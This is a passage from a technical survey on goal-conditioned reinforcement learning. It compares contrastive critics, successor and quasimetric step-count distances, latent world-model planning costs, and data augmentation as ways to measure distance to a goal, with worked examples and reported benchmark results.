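$$p(g\mid s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,P(s'=g\mid s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[p(g\mid s',a')\big].$$

The action $a'$ comes from the policy under evaluation, so training needs only single transitions from the data. It treats the observed next state as a true goal with weight $1-\gamma$. It also uses random states as goals with weight $\gamma$, scaling each one by how likely the current critic rates it from $(s',a')$ after removing the free term $c$. The critic can then combine the first half of one recording with the second half of another if the two halves meet.

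Zheng and colleagues report that, in problems small enough to list every state, this method needed about 1,500 times less data than the standard contrastive loss. On goal-reaching benchmarks, its median improvement in success rate over earlier methods was twofold. The designer can now choose the policy that the scores depend on, but a frequent goal still scores lower than a rare one at the same distance.

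### What the score says about distances between latents

The optimum fixes inner products between $\phi$ and $\psi$. It does not fix the distance between two $\phi$ vectors, because stretching $\phi$ and adjusting $\psi$ to match changes no score. What the scores do fix is the difference

$$\big(\phi(x)-\phi(y)\big)^\top\psi(g)=\log\frac{p(g\mid x)}{p(g\mid y)},$$

where $x$ and $y$ are two state–action pairs. This is the log of how much more likely the agent is to be at $g$ after $x$ than after $y$. If $\psi(g)=(0,1)$, moving $\phi$ by $(3,0)$ leaves the score for $g$ unchanged, while moving it by $(0,1)$ raises the score by 1. Euclidean distance counts the first move as three times as large.

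So this theory does not support RIG's Euclidean reward if the designer computes it with $\phi$ alone. The latents can still contain information about the distance to the goal. Eysenbach and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the $\phi$ vectors of an agent in a nine-room maze, and it predicted the length of the shortest path to the goal better than regressions on the features of a conventional agent or an untrained network. But a regression has a separately fitted weight for each coordinate, whereas Euclidean distance weights them all equally.

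### Subtracting the goal's score with itself

Myers and colleagues remove the frequency term by scoring the goal as if the agent were already there. Leaving out the action for the moment, the difference between the two scores is

$$f(g,g)-f(s,g)=\log\frac{p(g\mid g)}{p(g)}-\log\frac{p(g\mid s)}{p(g)}=\log\frac{p(g\mid g)}{p(g\mid s)}.$$

They call this the successor distance, $d(s,g)$. In the example, the agent passes through each goal once, so its occupancy of a goal from that goal itself is just the visit at step zero, $1-\gamma=0.1$. The corner scores $\log(0.1/0.001)\approx4.61$ with itself and the doorway $\log(0.1/0.05)\approx0.69$. Their distances are therefore $4.61-4.08=0.53$ and $0.69-0.48=0.21$, and the doorway is nearer again. Dividing by $\log(1/0.9)\approx0.105$ gives 5 steps and 2 steps. (Myers and colleagues write that the distance equals the number of steps when the agent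 reaches the goal after a fixed time and can stay there. It is proportional to that number, with $\log(1/\gamma)$ as the factor.)

When the time to reach the goal is random, their analysis implies

$$d(s,g)=-\log\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{T}\big],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps until the agent first reaches $g$. This is different from the average time. If the agent arrives after 2 steps half the time and after 20 steps otherwise, it needs 11 steps on average, but with $\gamma=0.9$ the distance is 0.76, the same as for a certain arrival after 7.3 steps. A reliable route of 8 steps would count as longer. Discounting rewards the chance of a quick arrival more than it punishes a long delay. If the agent arrives after 2 steps half the time and otherwise never, the average time is infinite, while the distance corresponds to about 8.6 steps.

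The formula also explains why the distance obeys the triangle inequality. The agent can't need longer to reach $g$ than to reach a waypoint $w$ first and then go on to $g$. Once it is at $w$, the remaining time no longer depends on how long it took to get there, so the expectation of the combined discount splits into a product:

$$\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{T(s,g)}\big]\ge\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{T(s,w)}\big]\,\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{T(w,g)}\big].$$

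Taking negative logarithms gives the triangle inequality, $d(s,g)\le d(s,w)+d(w,g)$. The distance from $s$ to $g$ can differ from the distance from $g$ to $s$, as it should if one direction is uphill, so $d$ is a quasimetric. Myers and colleagues prove the inequality both for a fixed policy and for the smallest distance any policy can achieve.

The result holds under several conditions:

- The proofs cover only discrete states. In a continuous space, an agent may never return to exactly the same state, and the goal's score with itself then depends on how the network generalizes. Myers and colleagues report good results in continuous tasks all the same.
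- The agent must have some chance of reaching the goal, or the distance is infinite.
- The occupancy must count step zero. If training draws goals only from later steps, as in the definition that Zheng and colleagues use, a goal that the agent passes only once has an occupancy of zero from itself.
- The loss must not leave free a term in the state and action. Ordinary InfoNCE does, and $\log c(s)-\log c(g)$ would remain in the difference. A free term in the goal alone cancels.
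- A critic trained on recordings yields the distance for the policy in those recordings, which can be much longer than the shortest possible one.

With an inner-product critic, the successor distance is $(\phi(g)-\phi(s))^\top\psi(g)$, the displacement between two state latents measured along $\psi(g)$. Stretching $\phi$ and making the compensating change to $\psi$ leaves this distance unchanged. A designer can therefore compute a definite distance from a trained critic without retraining, but needs both encoders to do so.

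### Which form of critic works best

Cosine similarity, an alternative to the inner product, never exceeds 1, so it could not reproduce the score of 4.08 in the example unless it were multiplied by a learned scale factor. Eysenbach and colleagues found that both normalizing the vectors and learning such a factor hurt performance, though they give no figures. Zheng and colleagues, who work on a closely related method, do normalize their vectors.

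A Euclidean critic, $-\|\phi(s,a)-\psi(g)\|$, can't exceed zero either, and it has no separate place to store the frequency of a goal. Myers and colleagues avoid both limitations by training the critic in the form

$$f(s,a,g)=c(g)-d(s,a,g).$$

A separate network learns $c(g)$, the term that depends only on the goal, and the architecture of $d$ guarantees the triangle inequality and a distance of zero from the goal to itself. After training, the method discards $c$ and keeps $d$. A second version first trains an ordinary inner-product critic, then fits the same kind of distance network to the difference of its scores.

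In a two-dimensional navigation task, recordings covered only parts of the routes the agent had to find. Myers and colleagues' method reached about 80% of goals, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method. One of the earlier methods used the same contrastive features without the distance network, which suggests that enforcing the triangle inequality helps an agent combine routes.

Myers and colleagues' comparison on AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to cross a maze from fixed recordings, gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. On the two large-maze datasets, the single-stage version succeeded in 68.0% and 74.5% of attempts, against 48.6% and 54.1% for the inner-product critic. But the inner-product figures match those Eysenbach and colleagues published in 2022 for five critics trained with the binary loss, although the newer table labels them as InfoNCE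 results. If Myers and colleagues took them from the older paper, the two methods differed in loss and training code as well as in the form of the critic.

For manipulation, by contrast, the inner-product critic scored higher. *Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026) reports that an inner-product critic trained on clean recordings solved an average of 29% of simulated cube-moving tasks. Quasimetric RL, which learns step counts with a network that obeys the triangle inequality, solved 1%. The 1% figure came from an earlier benchmark paper with a different training recipe, and the two methods estimate different quantities, so the gap is weak evidence about the form of the critic. None of these experiments compares inner products, cosines and Euclidean distances with everything else held fixed.

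### Longer action sequences

A single action usually changes the score very little. With a discount of 0.99, an action that wastes one step lowers the score by about 0.01. The policy has to learn from this difference even though the network's scores vary by several units between goals. Korniak and colleagues therefore have the critic encode the state together with a sequence of actions, as $\phi(s,a_1,\dots,a_H)$, and train the policy to output sequences of the same length.

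With three actions, average success rose by 31.7% in relative terms across 18 manipulation tasks learned from recordings and by 93.1% across 11 tasks where the agent collected its own data. Most of the improvement on recordings came from noisy ones. On a group of puzzles, for example, success rose from 9% to 34% with noisy recordings but stayed almost the same with clean ones (29% and 28%).

Korniak and colleagues also tested how well the critic identified the true future among a batch of candidates. Compared with a critic that saw only the state, accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the critic also saw one action and about 9.5 points higher when it saw a sequence of 30. The policy, however, succeeded most often with 5 actions, at about 72%, and almost never with 30. The 30-action critic still held usable information, since a policy derived from a 5-action critic trained to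 imitate it succeeded about 50% of the time. So a critic can estimate the occupancy better and still produce a worse policy, because the policy has to search a much larger space of sequences for the highest score.

### Written instructions as goals

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PRTS*, apply the contrastive critic to a robot model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Earlier work had already developed techniques for training such critics on robot recordings. In PRTS, the goal encoder $\psi$ receives the instruction $l$ instead of a goal state. Since every moment of a demonstration shares the same instruction, the program cannot draw a random future goal. It weights each moment by $\gamma^{T-t}$ instead, where $T-t$ is the number of steps left until the demonstration ends. The loss in which an instruction picks out matching moments then has the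 optimum

$$\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(l)=\log p(l\mid s,a)+C(l),$$

where $p(l\mid s,a)$ is the discounted occupancy of the completed task and $C(l)$ a free term for each instruction. The scores can therefore rank moments within a task but not compare progress between tasks. Subtracting a self-score would cancel $C(l)$, but an instruction is not a state that $\phi$ could encode, so a designer would have to use something like the last frame of a demonstration.

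Under the assumptions of Zhang and colleagues' proof, this score seems to measure only the number of steps remaining, although they argue that it captures more. The demonstrations come from a deterministic expert who always succeeds, so the log occupancy is $(T-t)\log\gamma$ plus a constant. With their discount of 0.995, the score rises by about 0.005 per step, or 1.0 over a demonstration of 200 steps. The demonstrations include no failed attempts, from which the critic could learn which states do not lead to the goal. The theorem also covers only one of the two contrastive losses that PRTS combines, and the system normalizes its vectors and learns a scale factor.

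On 11 tasks with a two-armed robot, with 20 trials each, PRTS succeeded in 95.9% of attempts, compared with 85.5% for $\pi_{0.5}$, a leading robot model that received the same final training. Comparing PRTS with a copy trained without the contrastive losses tests the critic more directly. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, the losses raised average success only from 97.8% to 98.4%. The gains were larger when the robot started from unfamiliar positions (56.1% to 72.4%) and when the camera images were noisy (72.3% to 81.3%).

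These gains are evidence that the contrastive losses improve what the network learns, but they don't test the score as a reward. PRTS never uses the score to choose an action. A separate component, trained to imitate demonstrations, produces the movements from the network's internal features.

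## The case for counting steps to the goal

The smallest number of actions that leads from a state $s$ to a goal $g$ depends only on the environment, whereas a contrastive critic's score depends on how the agent behaved while it collected the data. The step count therefore seems to be a distance that nobody has to choose. It doesn't use latent coordinates, so stretching the latent space can't change it. It doesn't use pixels either, so a robot arm doesn't count more than a puck just because it is larger. Latent distance ranked a pair of goals in opposite orders in the two exact world models, but the number of steps to each goal is the same in both.

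### A distance with a direction

Suppose that every action has one definite outcome. Let $d^*(s,g)$ be the length of the shortest action sequence from $s$ to $g$, or infinity if no sequence leads there. The empty sequence gives $d^*(s,s)=0$, and reaching any other state takes at least one action. For the triangle inequality, take a shortest sequence from $s$ to a waypoint $w$ and append a shortest one from $w$ to $g$. Together they lead from $s$ to $g$, and the shortest sequence can't be longer than that:

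$$d^*(s,g)\le d^*(s,w)+d^*(w,g).$$

So $d^*$ is a quasimetric. *Intrinsic-Energy Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Induce Quasimetric Spaces* (Kobanda and Radji, 2026) uses the same argument for continuous movement, with the least accumulated effort in place of the number of actions. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) proves the converse, that every quasimetric gives the lowest cost of reaching each goal in some environment. A narrower class of distances would therefore leave out the correct distance for some environments.

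In some environments, no encoder $e$ can make the latent distance $\|e(s)-e(g)\|$ equal to $d^*$, because the latent distance is always finite and the same in both directions. If an agent can knock a glass off a table but can't repair it, going from the intact state to the broken one takes one action, while the distance back is infinite. Symmetry is a problem even when both directions are possible. If a car needs 10 steps to roll down a hill and 40 to climb it, any symmetric distance gets at least one of the two wrong.

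Euclidean distance between latents can fail to match the number of steps between states, even when the agent can undo every action. Suppose a puck can be north, east, south or west of a post, and each action moves it to a neighbouring position. North and south are two steps apart, and east and west are each one step from both, so the latents for east and west must both lie exactly halfway between those for north and south. East and west would then have the same latent, however many dimensions the latent space has, although they are two steps apart.

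### Learning step counts from recordings

The simplest way to learn a temporal distance, meaning a number of steps between states, is regression on time gaps. Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, take two states from one recording, at times $i\le j$, and train a network $d_\psi$ to minimize

$$\big(d_\psi(s_i,s_j)-(j-i)\big)^2.$$

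The agent records its current behaviour, refits the distance, picks a goal from the states it has visited, and trains its policy with the negative distance as the reward. In 8 hours, a real robot hand using this method learned from camera images to turn a valve 180 degrees. A person indicated the goal with ten preference labels and gave no other supervision.

Regression learns the average number of steps between two states, which can be much larger than the minimum. If half of the recordings that connect the states take 4 steps and the other half take 20, a prediction of 12 minimizes the squared error. Short recordings cause underestimates instead, because a 50-step recording can't contain two states 100 steps apart.

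Regression also leaves out failures, because both states in a training pair come from a recording in which the agent got from one to the other. Hartikainen and colleagues describe a risky route that reaches the goal in 2 steps with probability $p$ and otherwise ends in a trap, and a safe route that takes 3 steps. The learned distance along the risky route is 2 however small $p$ is, so an agent that minimized this distance alone would always take the risk. They therefore train the policy to minimize the sum of distances over the whole attempt, so that falling into a trap far from the goal adds a large distance at every later step.

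Tian, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances*, replace the average with the shortest path by learning a value function $Q(s,a,g)$. Training fits it to 1 if the next image is the goal and otherwise to

$$\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a',g),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor. With discrete states and deterministic dynamics the optimum is $\gamma^d$, where $d$ is the smallest number of steps left after action $a$. With $\gamma=0.9$, a value of 0.59 means 5 steps. Because of the maximum, the value follows the best continuation, even if it comes from a different recording.

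A network trained only on goals the agent reached underestimates the distance to goals the agent can't reach. Adding random goals from other recordings helps only a little, because the arm's position alone usually shows that they are far away. Tian and colleagues instead add goals in which the arm's pose is almost the same as in the current image, so the network has to use the positions of the objects. As a cost function for a planner that predicts video, the learned distance beat earlier cost functions by at least 50% in relative terms on every task, after training only on random movements.

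Quasimetric RL, the method of Wang, Torralba and colleagues, uses a network that always satisfies the triangle inequality. If every action costs one step, it solves

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E\,[d_\theta(s,g)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d_\theta(s,s')\le 1\ \text{ for every recorded step } s\to s'.$$

Wang, Torralba and colleagues compare this maximization to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain limits how far apart they can get. Suppose one recording goes from A to B in 3 steps and another from B to G in 4. The constraints imply $d_\theta(A,G)\le7$, although no recording contains both A and G. If there is no shorter route, the maximization raises the distance to exactly 7. They prove that the method recovers $d^*$ if the network can represent every quasimetric and the data cover the environment well enough.

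They tested this on a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. Their method, Quasimetric RL, reproduced the true distances accurately, but the same objective with a symmetric Euclidean distance did not. On standard maze tasks, Quasimetric RL scored more than 37% higher than the best earlier method. The theorem doesn't guarantee such results in practice, though, and the method did badly on cube-moving tasks in the comparison by Korniak and colleagues.

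The proof assumes deterministic dynamics. Without this assumption, if a thrown ball lands in a bin one time in a hundred, a single recorded success is enough to count the bin as one step away.

### Reshaping the latents of a world model

A planner that looks only a few steps ahead needs an estimate of how many steps remain after its plan ends. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) shows this by replacing the learned model with the real simulator and scoring plans by the true spatial distance of the hand and objects from their targets. With five-step plans, success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five to twenty steps away. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compares three training objectives. Planning succeeded in 88% of attempts with the objective whose latent distance best predicted spatial distance (a score of 0.99), but in 98% with one that scored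 0.82.

Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, keep Euclidean distance and train the encoder to suit it. If $v_t=z_{t+1}-z_t$ is the displacement between consecutive latents, they add to the prediction loss a multiple of

$$1-\frac{v_t^\top v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|}.$$

This penalty is zero when the latents move in a straight line. The length of a straight path equals the distance between its ends, so the latent distance between two points on opposite sides of a wall now reflects the length of the detour around it instead of the short gap across it.

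However, straightness alone does not fix the distances. The penalty does not depend on the lengths of the displacements, so it is zero for a straight path with steps of length 1, 1 and 10. Stretching the latent space by $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ also keeps straight lines straight, so the penalty can differ between stretches only if some paths bend.

The theorem of Wang, Bounou and colleagues concerns how quickly gradient descent finds a plan. They assume that the next latent is $Az+Ba$, where $a$ is the action and $A$ and $B$ are matrices, with $B$ invertible. Let $\varepsilon<1$ be the largest factor by which $A-I$ lengthens any vector. For a plan of $K$ steps, the ratio between the steepest and shallowest curvature of the planning cost is then at most

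$$\kappa(B)^2\left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{2(K-1)},$$

where $\kappa(B)$ measures how unequally $B$ stretches different directions. A large ratio slows gradient descent. With $K=5$, the second factor is about 5 for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and about 140 for $\varepsilon=0.3$. The evidence that the distances follow step counts is separate, and consists of maps of mazes on which latent distance after straightening closely resembles the shortest path.

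Straightening raised success without replanning from 44% to 94% in a U-shaped maze and from 70% to 77% on Push-T, with a small trainable network on top of DINOv2 features. In a maze where touching the right wall moves the agent to the left side, the planner found a route that used the jump, so the encoder had learned more than visual similarity. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) adds the same penalty to LeWorldModel, and its gains are also less clear on Push-T than in other tasks. Wang, Bounou and colleagues acknowledge that a symmetric cost may be a poor choice where the agent can't undo its actions.

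*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder so that the negative latent distance, $V(s,g)=-\|e(s)-e(g)\|$, matches the value of a task that gives a reward of $-1$ per step until the agent reaches the goal. For each recorded step, the loss compares $V(s,g)$ with $-1+\gamma V(s',g)$. It weights errors much more heavily when the recorded step turned out better than the current estimate, so the estimate moves toward the best recorded behaviour. Another version replaces the norm with a quasimetric.

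| Encoder training | Wall, small actions | Wall, large actions | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with a regularizer | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Value, Euclidean distance | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Value, quasimetric | 71% | 96% | 63% |

The quasimetric helped even where the true step count is symmetric, which Destrade and colleagues attribute to a more expressive network. It may also have helped because Euclidean distance can't represent some symmetric step counts, as in the example of the post. Training the encoder on prediction and value together gave worse results than training it on value alone.

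Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Temporal-Distance-JEPA*, retrain LeWorldModel with a cost that depends on direction:

$$d(z_s,z_g)=\|p(z_s)-p(z_g)\|+\max_k\max\big(0,\,q_k(z_s)-q_k(z_g)\big),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are learned functions. If $q$ has one component, equal to 3 at the start and 1 at the goal, the second term adds 2 on the way there and nothing on the way back. Training fits $d$ to time gaps in demonstrations and pushes states from different recordings apart, up to a margin. It also trains the predictor over the five steps that the planner looks ahead.

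Planning with this cost raised success in Two-Room, where a doorway connects two rooms, from 97.4% to 100%. On a cube-moving task, Bai and Xiong raised success from 68.0% to 82.2% by planning with Euclidean distance between the retrained latents. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026), which trains the model to predict which states are reachable within a given number of steps, achieved 81.6% in the same test. The gain on cubes therefore doesn't depend on this cost.

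Push-T shows that a better estimate of time can be a worse planning cost. The learned cost ordered pairs of states by their time gap more accurately than Euclidean distance did (a rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.79), but planning with it succeeded in only 69% of attempts, against 86% with Euclidean distance. Most failures came after the agent touched the block, when success depends on small corrections to the block's position and angle. This is evidence against the learned estimate but not necessarily against $d^*$, since an error of a few steps matters much more near the goal than far from it.

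### Replacing only the planning cost

Retraining isn't always necessary. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, leave the world model unchanged and train a small network to compute the cost:

1. Freeze the encoder and predictor.
2. Choose a recording and a gap $\Delta$, anywhere from one step to the full length of the recording, and take two observations that are $\Delta$ steps apart.
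3. Encode both and train the network to output $\Delta$ from the two latents, given in random order. The main experiments use 100,000 such pairs.
4. To plan, run LeWorldModel's usual search, but use the network's estimate of the steps from each predicted final latent to the goal latent as the cost.

On 100 distant start-goal pairs in Two-Room, this raised LeWorldModel's success from 7.0% to 96.7%. A network trained on shuffled gaps scored 0%, so the time information was essential. Long gaps also mattered, since in a related test success was 97.5% with gaps of any length but 36.7% with gaps of up to 50 steps.

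The 7% baseline reflects the choice of distant goals, since LeWorldModel reached 97.4% in Bai and Xiong's Two-Room test. Half of the pairs lay within one room, and LeWorldModel solved only 10% of those, so the wall wasn't the only obstacle.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, use only the order of observations to train a small adapter on frozen latents, so that later observations on a successful route end up closer to the goal than earlier ones. The agent starts near the goal, where the original distance works well, and then practises from further and further away. Success rose from 54% to 98% in a two-room task and from 82% to 96% in a maze. The method needs a signal for when the agent has reached the goal.

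### What the count depends on

Time gaps reflect the behaviour that produced them. A recorded gap is only an upper limit on $d^*$, as Bai and Xiong point out, and regression doesn't find the lowest of these limits. Mylonas and Spyropoulos remove loops from their recordings for this reason. Value learning and Quasimetric RL can combine the best parts of poor recordings, but they can't find a passage that no recording contains. When Li and colleagues trained their cost function on data that rarely included the doorway, the success rate was 0%. Adding data that did include it raised the rate to 100%. The cost function also failed when they rotated the wall.

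The count also depends on the available actions. Destrade and colleagues recorded one dataset with steps of about 1 pixel and another with steps of about 2, so a 40-pixel trip takes roughly 40 steps in one and 20 in the other. Doubling the frame rate, with each action half as long, doubles every count but leaves the order of the counts unchanged. Adding an action can change that order. Suppose a puck is 8 pushes from its target and a lid needs 12 turns to close. With a new wrist that turns three times as far, the lid needs only 4 turns and becomes the nearer goal.

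Defenders of counting steps can reply that a distance for an agent should depend on what that agent can do. A designer can also measure seconds or energy instead of steps, since Quasimetric RL lets each step add any nonnegative amount to the distance. But the designer then has to choose that amount. In continuous environments, someone also has to decide what counts as reaching the goal. Li and colleagues count any position within 16 pixels of the goal as a success.

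An unreachable goal is infinitely far away, so a network has to approximate its distance with a large number, which discounting provides. In the task of Destrade and colleagues, the discounted step count to a goal $d$ steps away is $(1-\gamma^d)/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma=0.99$, this is 95 at 300 steps and 100 if the agent can never reach the goal. Very distant and unreachable goals therefore get similar values, and one more step after 300 adds only 0.05. Bai and Xiong instead use a margin between recordings, but this also pushes apart states that the agent could easily have connected and never did.

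### A dropped glass is one step away

Even an exact count of the steps left to reach the goal doesn't reflect which parts of the goal matter to the user. Suppose one plan leaves the puck on its target and the arm 15 steps from its pose in the goal image, while another leaves the puck slightly off target but needs only 12 steps to correct both the puck and the arm. The step count favours the plan that misplaces the puck. This is harmless if the agent has time to finish, because it reaches the whole goal sooner. If time runs out first, the arm ends up close to its goal pose but the puck is still off target.

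Harm is a separate problem. A robot holding a glass above a stone floor is one step from breaking it. If the goal image shows the glass intact, $d^*$ from the broken state is infinite, so an exact planner avoids dropping the glass. A cost trained on the time gaps between states taken in random order, like that of Li and colleagues, can instead place the broken glass one step from the goal. This happens because a recording of the accident contains the intact and broken states one step apart, and training fits the same gap in both directions.

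A directed distance removes this error only if training also makes the way back long. Even then, it doesn't penalize breaking a glass that is outside the goal image. If a route that knocks the glass over takes 8 steps and a safe one takes 10, the unsafe route counts as shorter. A designer can add a penalty of 1,000 steps for a breakage, and the lowest total between two states is still a quasimetric, but the designer has to choose that number because the dynamics don't determine it.

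## What data augmentation fixes and what it leaves open

With a step count, the designer cannot specify that a block's colour matters, or that the arm's final pose does not. Data augmentation is cruder but more direct. The designer picks changes that should make no difference, such as a colour shift or a crop, applies them to the training images, and trains the encoder to give an image and its altered copy the same latent. *DeGuV* (2025) writes the aim as $e(s)=e(\bar s)$, where $\bar s$ is the altered copy of $s$. If training achieves this exactly, two states that differ only in what the augmentation changes are at distance zero, so they receive the same latent-distance reward.

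### Content and style

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, worked out when this succeeds. They assume that an unknown map $f$ produces each image from two groups of hidden variables, content $c$ and style $s$, so that $x=f(c,s)$. The augmentation keeps $c$ fixed and may change $s$, so the altered copy is $\tilde x=f(c,\tilde s)$. Style in this sense need not be superficial, since it includes the puck's position if the augmentation moves the puck.

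The encoder minimizes

$$\mathbb E\,\|e(x)-e(\tilde x)\|^2-H(e(x)),$$

where each latent coordinate lies between 0 and 1, and the entropy $H$ is larger the more evenly the latents fill that range. InfoNCE approaches a loss of this kind as the number of negatives grows. The theorem states that every minimizer has the form $e(x)=T(c)$ for some invertible map $T$, under these conditions:

- The map $f$ is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so no two hidden states produce the same image.
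- The hidden variables are continuous, with positive density almost everywhere. Content and style may depend on each other.
- The augmentation never changes the content.
- Every style variable changes in some of the pairs, and can move to any nearby value.
- The encoder has as many coordinates as there are content variables, and training reaches the minimum.

The proof starts with an encoder that ignores style and spreads the contents evenly over the available range. For this encoder, the first term of the loss is zero and the entropy is as high as possible, so every other minimizer must match it on both. If a minimizer's latent depended on style anywhere, some pairs would land in that region and make the first term positive. A minimizer also can't map different contents to the same latent, because a smooth map onto an evenly filled range of the same dimension has to be invertible.

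In simulations with five content and five style variables, the latents predicted content almost fully ($R^2$ of at least 0.98). When style depended on content, the latents also predicted style quite well ($R^2$ of 0.80), because style could be inferred from content.

### The distances that remain open

The theorem guarantees that the distance between two images' latents is zero exactly when the images have the same content. The map $T$ can change every other distance.

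For example, suppose an encoder spreads two content variables evenly over a unit square. The goal is at (0.6, 0.5) and two other states are at (0.8, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.5), so their distances from the goal are 0.2 and 0.4. We then rotate points within 0.1 of the square's centre by 180 degrees, leave points 0.3 or more from the centre in place, and reduce the angle smoothly in between. As with Hauberg's swirl, the latents keep the same overall distribution, and they still ignore style, so the loss is unchanged. But the goal is now at (0.4, 0.5), so the distances become 0.4 and 0.2.

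The training pairs can't rule this out because the two views in a pair have identical content, so they contain no information about how far apart two different contents should be. The results that fix distances up to rotation use pairs in which every hidden variable changes a little.

With a single content variable, a swirl is impossible and the entropy term does determine the distance. The latent for a given value must then be the share of the training data with a smaller value, or one minus that share. If the puck is in the left half of the table in 90% of the images, crossing the left half covers a latent distance of 0.9 and crossing the right half covers 0.1.

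*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls augmentation methods fundamentally limited because they do not build task-specific information into the latent space. A designer could make the encoder ignore the arm by painting a different arm pose into each augmented copy of an image. But in this theory, no augmentation can make an error in the arm's pose count a tenth as much as an error in the puck's position.

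### A red block and a blue block

Suppose the goal image shows a red block on the left of a grey table, and training shifts hues at random around the colour wheel. A shift of 240 degrees turns the red block blue but leaves the table unchanged, because grey has no hue. The red-block and blue-block images are then two views of one image, so a perfectly trained encoder gives them the same latent, and a robot that puts a blue block on the left gets the highest possible reward.

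If both blocks are on the table, hue shifts alone do not force "red left, blue right" and "blue left, red right" to share a latent. A shift turns both hues by the same angle, so one that turns the red block blue also turns the blue block green, not red. But many augmentation recipes also convert some images to grey. If the two blocks come out equally dark, both arrangements have the same grey copy. Each arrangement must share a latent with that copy, so they share one with each other, even though no single augmentation turns one into the other.

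Position can disappear in the same way. If a puck sits on a blank table and the augmentation is a random shift of up to four pixels, ten shifts in a row can link positions 40 pixels apart, so keeping each shift small does not preserve the puck's absolute position. If a painted target is also in view, it shifts with the puck, and the gap between them is the same in both views. The goal "puck on the target" therefore remains usable, but "puck in the middle of the picture" does not. Crops can remove more information, because a crop may cut the puck out of one view. The loss then pulls the embeddings of an image with a puck and an image without one together, which trains the encoder to ignore even the gap between puck and target.

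### What trained encoders keep

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested common augmentations on Causal3DIdent, a dataset of rendered images showing seven kinds of object under a coloured spotlight. They trained encoders with eight-dimensional latents using InfoNCE, then tried to predict each known factor from the latents. The table gives accuracy for the kind of object and $R^2$ for the other factors.

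| Augmentation | Kind of object | Object position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Image rotation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

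Colour distortion removed hue and crops removed position, as the examples would suggest. But small crops alone removed almost everything, including the kind of object (guessing among seven kinds would score 0.14). This is probably because two crops of one image share a background hue that few other images have, so the encoder can match them by that hue alone. Adding colour distortion blocks this shortcut, and position comes back (0.69) despite the crops. Testing two augmentations separately therefore doesn't show what the encoder will ignore when a designer combines them.

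In the last row, the latents also predicted the spotlight's position with an $R^2$ of 0.93, even though that position was independent of the kind of object. These figures don't quite support von Kügelgen and colleagues' interpretation that the kind of object was the only content isolated.

The result also depends on which layer the latents come from. With small crops and colour distortion, background hue could be predicted with an $R^2$ of only 0.02 from the final layer, but 0.58 from an earlier one. Distances computed from the earlier layer can therefore still reflect background hue, which the augmentation was meant to remove.

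In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) added random rotations by multiples of 90 degrees to the augmentations in MoCo, a standard contrastive method, and tested the effect on photographs. A linear classifier's accuracy in telling which way an image had been turned fell from 61.1% to 43.3%, while accuracy in recognizing objects fell only from 81.0% to 79.4%. The theory does not fully explain the drop in rotation accuracy, which recovered only to 45.5% when both views of an image had the same rotation and the loss no longer trained the encoder to ignore it.

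Their remedy is to train several latent spaces on top of a shared network. One ignores all the augmentations, and each of the others stays sensitive to one of them. Accuracy on rotation rose to 65.2%, and accuracy on object recognition stayed at 80.2%. If a designer joins the spaces into one long latent, however, the distance depends on how many spaces there are. Suppose there is one space that ignores all the augmentations, one for rotation and one for colour. A difference in the kind of object shows up in all three, but a difference in colour shows up in only one. If a difference adds 1 to the squared distance for each space it shows up in, the kind of object counts three times as much as colour.

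In *Invariance-adapted decomposition and Lasso-type contrastive learning*, Koyama, Miyato and Fukumizu (2022) divide a single latent more finely, into blocks of coordinates changed by the same augmentations. A designer could then leave out the colour block for one task and keep it for another. Each block is again determined only up to an invertible map.

### Augmentation in visual control

Three methods from 2020, CURL, RAD and DrQ, made augmentation common in reinforcement learning from images, and each uses it differently. *Now You See That* (2026) describes CURL as training the encoder contrastively on altered views of the same observation. According to *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026), RAD applies augmentation broadly to the images an agent learns from, and DrQ averages its value estimates over several altered copies. Only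 CURL directly trains the encoder to produce similar latents. An agent trained with DrQ can assign two images the same value even if their latents are far apart, so its training doesn't guarantee that latent distance will work as a reward.

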